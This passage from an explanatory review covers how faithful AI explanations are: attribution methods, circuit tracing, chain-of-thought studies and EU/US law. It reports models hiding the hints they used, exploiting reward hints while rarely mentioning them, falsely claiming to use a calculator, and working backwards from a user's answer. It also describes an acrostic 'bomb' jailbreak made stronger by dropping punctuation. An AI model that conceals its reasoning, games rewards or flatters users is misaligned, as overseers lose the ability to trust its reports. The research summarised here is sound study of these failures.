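Someone who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin would be right half the time in each case, which also adds up to 1.

The theorem applies only to types of model flexible enough to behave one way near the input and quite differently further away. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this, but linear models can't, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so SHAP could still usually be right about the networks that developers actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They then checked these predictions by running the networks on altered inputs.

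SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to the level of guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which concentrate on the area near the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. No method did much better than guessing on images. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a similar weakness for features inside a model, where SHAP moderately tracked which features mattered but not the direction of their effects.

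Attributions can mislead even when the model is simple. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a family of simple one-feature formulas and proved that, under certain conditions, a complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions also fail for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes crediting groups of features instead of individual ones.

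These results matter for functional understanding because people naturally read a positive contribution as "more of this would raise the output" and a contribution of zero as "this makes no difference". Bilodeau and colleagues show that neither inference is reliable in general. They cite researchers who concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility rules for cancer trials had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment, which the values alone could not establish. A doctor who relies on SHAP also needs either a reason to think the model behaves simply for patients similar to hers or a test of how it behaves for them.

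Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such a test. Once people have decided exactly what they want to know, they can run the model many times on suitably altered inputs and look at the results. For one feature, the chance of detecting that the model is sensitive to it after n runs is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

where δ is how far the tester changes the feature, ε is the smallest change in output that matters, and L is a limit on how fast the output can change. If the tester changes the feature by up to 5%, looks for a change in output of 1%, and L is 1, five runs are enough for a 92% chance of detection. The test also never raises a false alarm.

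The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that might act together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would give a chance of more than 90%. Computers can often do that many runs, but the guarantee depends on knowing L, the limit on how sharply the output can change, which testers of a black-box model may not know. Without such a limit, they could miss a sharp change between two tested values.

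## Do explanations from a model's internals or its own words do better?

LIME, SHAP and global surrogates all run a model on many inputs and summarise the results in a simpler form. Researchers can also examine what happens inside a model, or read what a language model writes about its own answers. Afroogh and colleagues treat work on internals as separate from explainable AI because it aims to find out how the model computes its outputs rather than to build a second model for users. In practice the two overlap, since the best-known method for tracing a language model's internal steps also begins by building a second model.

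### Swapping internal states

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers think produces some behaviour, and a circuit account adds a claim about what each component computes. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026), which builds on Kästner and Crook's case for mechanistic work, describes how to produce such an account. Researchers break the behaviour into smaller operations, find the components that perform them, and reassemble these in a model.

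The usual test of such an account is a swap:

1. Write the account as a small algorithm with a named intermediate result.
2. Choose the place in the network where, according to the account, that result appears.
3. Run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, and record its internal states.
4. Run the base again, but replace the state at the chosen place with the one from the source.
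5. Make the same replacement in the algorithm, and see whether the two outputs agree.

The share of swaps on which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Suppose the triage software is a small neural network. A researcher thinks it first computes N = 1 − A, which is 1 for patients without asthma, and then multiplies N by severity. The base is a severe patient with asthma, and the source is a mild patient without asthma. The software sends both home. If the researcher copies N from the source's run into the base's run, the account predicts 1 × 1 = 1, a referral. A referral would support the account, because the two patients' ordinary outputs give no reason to expect one.

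A rival account is that the network first flags severe asthmatics, B = SA, and then refers severe patients without a flag, S(1 − B). Both accounts give the same decision for every patient, so comparing outputs can't distinguish them, but a swap can. Suppose the source is a mild patient with asthma, for whom N and B are both 0. Copying N = 0 into the run for the severe asthmatic leaves the decision unchanged, while copying B = 0 changes it to a referral.

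### Circuit tracing

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Each layer consists mainly of attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and a block of artificial neurons, which processes the information at each position. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things.

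Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a substitute for the neurons at the AI company Anthropic. It consists of millions of "features", of which only a few are active at any moment, and many of them respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". The features active in one layer can contribute to that layer's output and to the output of every later layer:

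ŷ_ℓ = sum over ℓ′ ≤ ℓ of W(ℓ′→ℓ) · a_ℓ′.

Here a_ℓ′ lists how active each feature in layer ℓ′ is, W(ℓ′→ℓ) holds the strengths of their contributions to layer ℓ, and ŷ_ℓ is the substitute's estimate of y_ℓ, the output of the original neurons in that layer. Training minimises

sum over ℓ of ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + a penalty for having many active features.

This has the same form as LIME's objective, with one term for mismatch and another for complexity. The main difference is that the substitute has to match the model's internal states at every layer, whereas LIME's only has to match the model's outputs.

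Replacing the original neurons with the features gives a "replacement model". The largest one for an 18-layer language model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set was fairly demanding because it excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. Even so, the replacement model run by itself is a poor guide to the original's outputs.

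To study a prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add an error term at each layer, equal to the difference between what the original model's neurons produced and what the features produced. They also copy the original model's attention patterns instead of explaining them. The corrected version then reproduces the original model's output on that prompt exactly. The method guarantees this match, so, like the sum of SHAP values, it is not evidence that the explanation is right.

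The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs, and each connection shows how much one node contributed to another. A full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers prune it, which typically removes nine nodes out of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. They then group related features by hand and label the groups.

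### Where the graphs help and where they fail

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed a two-step route, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin, as well as a direct route from Dallas to Austin.

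The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. When the researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the original model uses the Texas step, because if it had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, swapping the state features should not have made it name California's capital.

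A graph can also lead researchers to inputs they might not have tried. One prompt hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words and asked how to make one. The model began to answer and refused only after its first sentence. The researchers' analysis suggested that starting a new sentence made a refusal more likely, so they asked the model to leave out punctuation, which made the trick somewhat more effective. As with CLIP's neurons for written words, knowing the mechanism suggested what to test, but the researchers still had to run the model to see the effect.

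Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Some of the failures have known causes. When the model correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed only that it had picked out the option marked "B". The model had recognised the correct date through its attention patterns, which the method copies but doesn't explain. Another prompt was a request, written in scrambled spelling, for malicious software, which the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace the cause of the refusal.

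Some intervention results are also stronger evidence than others. Ameisen and colleagues usually perturb whole groups of features, try several layers, and report the layer with the largest effect. Their method of intervening forces some effects on nearby features to agree with the graph. Effects on the model's final output are better evidence because the method doesn't guarantee that they will agree.

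More systematic tests gave mixed results. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. One layer after a perturbation, the changes in the corrected replacement and the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their descriptions may be accurate only at a very coarse level.

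Labels are another source of error, even when the numbers are right. For sums such as 36 + 59, the researchers could check each feature against all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100, and they found that they had mislabelled several features. For instance, they had labelled one feature as representing sums ending in 5, when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Few topics allow such a complete check, so a feature wrongly labelled "harmful request" would be much harder to notice.

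### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

Ameisen and colleagues warn that their substitute could match the original perfectly on its training data and still behave differently on unusual inputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) had shown this in small language models, using other ways of simplifying their internals.

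The researchers trained two-layer models on sequences of brackets, such as "([])", with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the matching opening bracket, which may be far back in the sequence. The researchers then simplified the information that the second layer uses to select positions in the sequence. One method kept only the few directions along which this information varied most across a sample of training sequences.

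When the simplified model kept only four directions, it made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Someone who had studied only the simplified model would have wrongly expected the original to fail on many of the new arrangements.

Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. It made the second layer attend to a single bracket instead of several. It matched the original closely until the nesting was deeper than anything in training. At those depths, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better, so an overseer who relied on the simplified version would have been too confident about the original.

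Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models that completed code. The simplified models matched the originals better on Java, the language in the training data, than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was widest for tasks that need a precise rule, such as repeating a name from earlier in the program. For one component involved in such copying, agreement fell from 75% on Java to as low as 61% on another language. But they found no clear gap on Java code with unusually deep nesting, so simplified models do not always match the originals less well on unfamiliar data.

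"Refer if severe" failed in the same way at a hospital that had never seen an asthmatic. An explanation drawn from a model's internals therefore still needs a stated range over which it holds. Attempts to get around a safeguard, such as the scrambled request for malicious software, are often unusual by design and so may fall outside that range, yet they are the prompts an overseer would most want a graph to explain.

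### Many accounts can pass the same tests

Several conflicting explanations may fit a model's behavior, even on familiar data. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR with everything else removed, and found 85. For each part, they listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with its behaviour. This gave an average of about 536 readings per part, or 45,543 in total. They then worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network where swaps would succeed every time. They found 159 such matches, including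 some for each algorithm.

The median number of possible explanations for a network grew from 38 to 910,000 as the width of its hidden layers rose from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. None of the networks had exactly one explanation.

These networks are tiny. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over to large language models, but they think someone would have to show why it disappears. They did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

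Some philosophers would not regard this as a defect. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules, choosing the level that suits their purpose without calling any one of them correct. Williams and colleagues want researchers to judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand causes, make predictions and intervene.

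This is a good answer when two accounts describe a network in more or less detail, just as an account of an organ and an account of its cells can both be true. But the accounts that Méloux and colleagues counted have the same purpose and the same kind of simplification, and they still disagree about which operations the network performs or where.

How much the disagreement matters depends on the task. Anyone who wants to predict the network's output can use any of the 45,543 accounts, because they all describe it as computing XOR. In the triage example, a doctor can use either S(1 − N′) with N′ = A or S(1 − B) with B = SA, since both give the same decisions. But an engineer who wants to correct the treatment of asthmatics by altering one component needs to know which account is right. Otherwise, the change might have no effect or damage something else. This kind of ambiguity therefore limits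 functional understanding less than mechanistic understanding, as long as the competing accounts also give the same predictions for untested inputs.

### When the swap test is too easy

Researchers rarely find an intermediate result in a single neuron. They usually assume the network spreads it over many neurons, and they train an "alignment map" to find it. The map translates the internal state into new coordinates, the researcher swaps one or more of those coordinates between two inputs, and the map translates the result back. Researchers have mostly used simple maps that only rotate the coordinates.

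In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be as complicated as anyone likes, any network matches any algorithm for the same task, given a few assumptions. The main ones are that the network solves the task, that no layer loses information about the input, and that every layer has some state that would lead to each possible output. Roughly, this is because a powerful enough map can do the computation that the researcher credits to the network. It can recover the inputs from the states, compute what the algorithm would do after the swap, and return a state that makes the network do the same.

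The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a competent language model completes with "Juana". The algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks one. With a complicated map, the swaps succeeded 100% of the time on test sentences, even in language models that had random parameters and could not do the task. With a simple linear map, the success rate came close to 100% only when the language model was fully trained.

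If a network with random weights can pass a test, passing it is not evidence of what a trained network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues made a similar point when they randomised a network's weights and found that some saliency maps stayed the same.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that limiting researchers to linear maps does not solve the problem. The paper describes a language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". If we add a neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female but connects to nothing later in the model, the model's outputs stay exactly the same. Yet a linear map can combine this neuron with the direction inside the model that controls singular and plural verbs. Swapping the combined state between a sentence about a man and one about a woman then changes the verb, as if the model used gender to choose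 between "is" and "are".

They call such a combination a parasite feature. It needs one direction that separates the inputs and another that controls the output, even if the model never uses the first to set the second. They proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever both directions are present and separate the cases clearly enough. They then found the false link between gender and verbs in a real language model.

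Their second example is more worrying because researchers had taken the false account seriously. Adding 27 and 64 by the school method means carrying a 1 from the ones column to the tens. A published benchmark had suggested that language models might contain a feature for this carried 1. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, the researchers found a map that let them copy "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64, which changed the answer from 91 to 81. But deleting the two directions that the map had found only lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random directions left it at 99.1%. The model hardly seemed to need the feature, even though the researchers could use it to change the answer.

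The deletion is strong evidence but not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. *Parasite Features* also reports that in ordinary subject-verb agreement, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects lined up with the one that controlled the verb, while in the parasitic cases the two were at right angles.

In a network that really followed the rule "refer if severe", a parasite feature could make it look as though asthma mattered. The network might represent asthma somewhere without using it, and a swap that joined this representation to the direction controlling referral would change the decision. A much simpler test, adding asthma to a severe patient's record and running the network again, would expose the mistake because the decision would not change. But changing the inputs could not show how Llama adds, since the school method and the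 model's real method give the same sums.

### What language models write about their reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. A reader can follow it without technical tools, and it often reads like an explanation a person might give. It is faithful only if it describes what produced the answer.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested models' own explanations in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding irrelevant cues to questions. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was "(A)". In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. The cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points on 13 reasoning tasks. The models wrote arguments for the answers the cues pointed to, and of 426 such explanations the researchers read, only one mentioned the cue.

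Those models are now very old, and developers have since trained models to reason at length. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, using six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether it mentioned the hint in its reasoning. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

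Further training that rewarded correct answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of prompts, yet in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

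These experiments show that the models' written reasoning left something out, but not how the models reached their answers. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to examine three examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it using the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, but the method might have missed one.

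In the third example, the user claimed to have solved a problem by hand and gotten 4. The problem was to multiply the same cosine by 5. The graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it presented as the value of the cosine. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's written steps changed to reach the new one. When they changed the suggested answer in the square root problem, the model still reached the correct result.

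The researchers chose these examples and already suspected what they would find, so the results do not show that graphs could detect unfaithful reasoning in general. The graph also did not show why the model used the user's answer.

Asking a model how it reached an answer can be even less informative. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel routes, one for the last digit and others for the rough size of the sum. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1. It presumably learned that explanation from text in which people explain addition, and its actual method from practice in predicting sums.

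A model may also leave something out because its training discouraged mentioning it. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, such as giving higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. They also penalised the model for mentioning these flaws. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the flaws that was active in all 100 conversations they tried. When they suppressed this feature and related ones, the chance that the model would begin such a verse fell from about 48% to 12%. An overseer who only read the model's answers about itself could have missed this. But the researchers knew how the model had been trained, which made the feature much easier to find.

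### When a model has to write its steps down

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that people had drawn too strong a conclusion from the hint experiments. A model can copy an answer from a hint without writing anything about it, so its failure to mention the hint shows little about harder tasks. METR therefore repeated the experiment with hints that models could use only by writing out several steps. In those cases, the written reasoning almost always showed that the model had used the hint.

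METR also distinguished between two standards that the word "faithful" can blur. The first is whether a model's written reasoning truthfully reports everything that influenced its answer. The second is whether the reasoning contains enough information for a reader to tell what the model was doing. Reasoning that fails the first standard can still be useful by the second.

The argument is convincing for work that a model cannot do without writing. Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a long calculation has to pass through the text. But a model may answer a hard problem using a much easier process, which it can carry out without writing it down. Claude 3.5 Haiku could not compute the cosine, but it could divide 4 by 5, so it could work backwards from the user's answer without showing that step. Yanda Chen and colleagues similarly found that models acknowledged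 hints less often on the harder of their two sets of questions, even though the hints were just as easy to use.

This limits how much the argument supports functional understanding. Suppose a hospital uses a language model for triage, and the model has learned to keep asthmatics at home. A single word in the record is enough to change the decision, so the model can reach it without writing about asthma. Its reasoning for a severe asthmatic might accurately cite stable oxygen levels and a helpful family but never mention asthma, and METR's result gives a doctor no reason to expect otherwise. The same holds for any bias that depends on one easily read fact, such as a patient's age, sex or address.

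Written reasoning would be more helpful if the model had to calculate a risk score from twelve measurements. The doctor could then see which measurements it used and check the arithmetic. She still would not know how the score would change for a different patient, because the text describes one calculation. To find out whether a fact the text did not mention also affected the result, she would have to change that fact and rerun the model.

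These experiments tested models released by mid-2025. Later training may have made written reasoning more or less faithful, so the 25% and 39% rates may not apply to current models.

### How these explanations differ from surrogates

The replacement model in circuit tracing is a kind of surrogate, but it has to meet stricter requirements than most. A surrogate that had to match the triage software's internal states as well as its decisions would be less likely to use the inhaler in place of asthma, because those states might respond differently to the two facts. It could still do so if the two always appeared together in the training data.

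A model's written reasoning differs more from a surrogate. Nobody fits it to the model's behaviour, and when it comes before the answer, it can help produce the answer, which a surrogate never does. A tester can therefore edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Reasoning that the model writes after the answer plays no part in producing it. It is another output of the black box, and needs checking against the model as much as a surrogate does.

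Both kinds of explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Researchers choose the labels on a graph of a model's internals and tend to show the parts that make sense to them. Language models learn from human writing, so their reasoning sounds like a person's whether or not it describes how they reached their answer. A doctor may find it harder to doubt a fluent paragraph about her own patient than a bar chart.

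A model's written reasoning is also easier to obtain than a trace of its circuits. Anyone who can use a language model can read its reasoning, if the company displays it. Tracing a circuit requires access to the model's parameters, expensive training of a substitute model, and a lot of experts' time. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) let outsiders produce graphs for popular models whose parameters are public. A hospital that buys access to a closed model cannot do this and would depend on the developer.

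## What must an overseer be able to do, and what does the law ask?

Overseeing a model involves at least four tasks: accepting or overriding each output, noticing systematic faults, deciding when to stop using the model, and giving reasons to the people it affects. In a hospital, a doctor usually does the first and last, while managers or safety staff do the other two. Each task requires different knowledge of the model.

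| Task | What the overseer needs to know about the model | In the triage example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or override one output | Which changes to this patient's record would change the output | The software would refer this severe patient if she did not have asthma |
| Notice a systematic fault | How the output varies with a fact across many patients | The software never refers anyone with asthma |
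| Decide when to stop | How often the model is wrong, about whom, and how common those patients are | It is wrong about severe asthmatics, who make up 3% of patients |
| Give reasons to the person affected | Which facts decided the output, in terms the person can follow and dispute | The software advised against admission because of the asthma |

Deciding when to stop using a model is mostly a matter of how reliable it is, but an overseer who knows what the model depends on can spot trouble earlier. The triage software is wrong only about severe asthmatics, so its accuracy is 100% minus their share of the patients. If doctors working alone are right 95% of the time, the software does better only while severe asthmatics make up less than 5% of patients. A manager who knew this could predict trouble before installing the software at a clinic for lung disease, while one who knew only that it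 had been 97% accurate elsewhere would have to wait for it to make mistakes.

### Does an overseer need an explanation?

Hatherley and colleagues took their three ethical worries about black-box models from Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020), which doubts whether interpretability is the remedy. Krishnan argues that the word has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms. People usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. Calling the difficulty a "black box problem" therefore mistakes one possible solution for the problem itself and draws attention away from other solutions.

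Krishnan also distinguishes causes from justifications. According to Pedeferri's (2021) summary, also titled *Against Interpretability*, tracing an input's path through a neural network would be like answering "Why do you think so?" by describing your neurons. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for giving up the concept of interpretability.

The complaint about vagueness applies less to functional understanding, because a tester can check whether someone correctly predicts how an output would change. But Krishnan is right that overseers can do some of their work without functional understanding. A model's good record on similar patients can justify relying on its output, as people who judge models by reliability alone argue.

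Discrimination is often easier to find in the outputs than in an explanation, but an overseer has to know which groups to compare. If a record contains 20 yes-or-no facts, there are 190 pairs of facts and 1,140 sets of three, and a fault might affect only patients with one particular combination. An explanation that names one of those facts, such as asthma, narrows the search.

Krishnan's third problem, how to reconcile a disagreement between a person and a model, is harder to solve with a record of accuracy alone.

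### When a doctor disagrees with the model

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe a hypothetical case. A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with mild chest pain and sudden shortness of breath. A scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. Clots in the lung can be fatal without treatment, but small ones may not always need it, and blood thinners are risky for this patient, who has kidney disease and has previously bled from the gut. A system called PE-TER, which performs about as well as doctors do, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr. Parker, an experienced clinician, would give no drugs and monitor the patient closely.

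Some philosophers think Dr. Parker should defer to PE-TER. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens, for example, consider this reasonable because such a system has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. Pozzi and colleagues reply that Dr. Parker has evidence that PE-TER lacks. She can see that the patient is stable, and the patient has told her about bad experiences with blood thinners.

Many guidelines instead require that a human be able to overrule the system, without specifying when. Pozzi and colleagues warn that overruling can also cause harm, as in 2015, when five people were seriously injured at a theme park after staff overrode a rollercoaster's computerised safety system. They found little research on similar harm in medicine, so it is hard to say how common it is there.

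Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose asking a second doctor whenever the first disagrees with the system. This could delay urgent treatment, and the second doctor might disagree with both.

Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard procedure for settling such disagreements. They want doctors to ask where a disagreement comes from, since the doctor and the system may have used different evidence, weighed the same evidence differently, or prioritized different values. Dr. Parker might repeat a test, or choose a short course of blood thinners as a compromise. They add that a doctor and a system can agree and both be wrong, and that their agreement may make the doctor more confident.

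This is sensible advice, but Dr. Parker can follow it only if she knows what PE-TER's recommendation depends on. If the history of bleeding played no part in it, a compromise would give weight to a mistake. If PE-TER took the bleeding into account and still recommended a full dose, she has more reason to reconsider. Pozzi and colleagues doubt that post-hoc explanations reliably help, and point to indicators of the system's reliability instead. Those indicators would not show her which of the two had happened. She could find out by rerunning PE-TER with more and less serious histories of bleeding. If the recommendation never changed, she would have good evidence that the history makes no difference to it for this patient.

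An overall record of accuracy can even lead a doctor to defer to the software when the doctor is more likely to be right. Suppose again that doctors are right about 95% of patients and the triage software about 97%, that the doctors' mistakes are spread evenly, and that one in eight mild patients has asthma. Among 2,000 patients, the doctors would want to admit 137 whom the software would send home. The software would be right about 80 of these, or 58%, so a doctor who knew only the overall record would defer to it. But it would be right about all 70 patients without asthma and only 10 of the 67 with it. A doctor who knew that the advice depended on asthma would know to check the software's record for patients with the same asthma status.

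Such disagreements can end in court. Blackman and Veerapen describe a dispute about whether doctors could defend themselves if following or rejecting an unexplained output led to harm. Some think doctors could not, because they would have no reasons to cite. Others reply that a court would ask whether the doctor acted with reasonable care, and that expert witnesses would need the model's training and test data more than an explanation.

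Blackman and Veerapen take the second view. They compare a black-box model to clinical guidelines, which doctors use alongside everything else they know, even though about half of the recommendations are based on expert opinion alone. The comparison works for the patient's overall care. However, a doctor can read a guideline to see which patients it covers, while she cannot tell from the triage software's advice that the software treats asthma as a reason to stay at home.

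### What the law asks for

The main legal texts differ in whom they protect and what must be explained. The EU's AI Act has separate articles on transparency to the organisations that use a system (Article 13), human oversight (Article 14) and explanations for people affected by a decision (Article 86). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right to information about automated decisions. In the United States, an exemption from medical device regulation depends partly on whether clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation. None of these provisions sets a test of fidelity.

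| Provision | Must the explanation be faithful? | Must it be intelligible? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions must be correct, but there is no separate standard for explanations of single outputs | Yes, to the organisation using the system |
| AI Act, Article 14 | By implication, since overseers must be able to interpret outputs correctly | Yes, to the overseer |
| AI Act, Article 86 | By implication, about the system's role in the decision | Yes, to the person affected |
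| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Yes | Yes, to the person affected |
| US exemption for clinical software | Yes, if "basis" means what the software actually used | Yes, to the clinician |

### The EU AI Act

Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the outputs and use them appropriately. The instructions for use must be correct and comprehensible. Where relevant, they must also cover the system's performance for particular groups and any features that help explain its output. A developer could supply heat maps for this purpose without having to show how well they match the model.

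Article 14 covers most of the overseer's tasks. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret outputs correctly, and stop the system. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output. Pozzi and colleagues cite this provision among those that don't specify when to overrule. A doctor who believed the explanation "refer if severe" could override the triage software but would misunderstand its limitations. The article therefore seems to require more than a plausible explanation, but it gives no method for checking one.

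If a decision significantly affects people in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 86 of the AI Act gives them a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) points out that neither the Act nor the GDPR specifies what would make an explanation of a medical recommendation meaningful.

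The right also covers less of medicine than its wording might suggest, because it applies only to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, with some exceptions. That list includes emergency patient triage, so the right would cover the triage software if an emergency department used it. A system such as PE-TER would more likely count as high-risk because it is a medical device, in which case Article 86 would not apply.

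Ankolekar proposes judging explanations by whether patients can use them. After an appointment, a patient should be able to state what the system recommended, how confident it was, where it performs poorly and what the alternatives are. This would be a good test of intelligibility, but a patient could repeat a false explanation perfectly, so the hospital would have to check separately that the explanation matches the model.

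Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the requirements for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2028 for the rest, mainly AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The human oversight duties for Annex III uses stay the same. It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect, because it is in a different chapter of the Act and the delay may not cover it.

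Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly provided extra time. For explanations, that time could be useful if standards bodies used it to define what "correctly interpret" requires.

### The ruling on automated decisions

The clearest legal demand for faithful explanations comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her indicated that her credit was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

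An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that CK should receive the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the firm should also give her a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. This would have been a kind of fidelity check, since CK could have compared the stated rule with the results.

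The EU court did not go that far, but it held that people can demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would meet this requirement, and a system's complexity does not excuse a failure to explain it. The Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

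The words "actually applied" exclude an explanation that merely sounds reasonable. They are also a problem for surrogates, which can match a model's decisions while using different features or combining them differently. A counterfactual fits the ruling better because it can be simple and still exactly true of the model. But someone has to choose which changes to report, and may leave out the one that mattered most.

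CK could tell something was wrong because the explanation contradicted the decision. A severe asthmatic who was told that the triage software refers all severe patients would notice a similar contradiction. But a mild asthmatic who was wrongly told that the decision depended on asthma would have no reason to doubt the explanation. Most people who receive a false explanation are probably in the mild asthmatic's position.

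The Austrian court had asked whether people must receive enough information to verify an explanation. The EU court described what the explanation must contain but gave no procedure for verifying it. If a company claims that the information includes trade secrets, it must give that information to the competent authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. Data protection authorities can also demand any information they need for their work. They could therefore test an explanation against the model, but the ruling does not require them to.

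The GDPR right may not help many patients, because it concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Ankolekar finds it paradoxical that keeping a doctor in charge, which is meant to protect patients, may weaken their claim to an explanation. But a doctor's involvement may not always take a decision outside the rule. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU court treated calculating a credit score as itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on the score. A patient might make a similar argument about a hospital whose doctors almost always follow the software.

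### Independent review in the United States

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is not regulated as a medical device. To qualify for this exemption, the software must, among other conditions, let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on it. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, which rules out most systems that produce heat maps.

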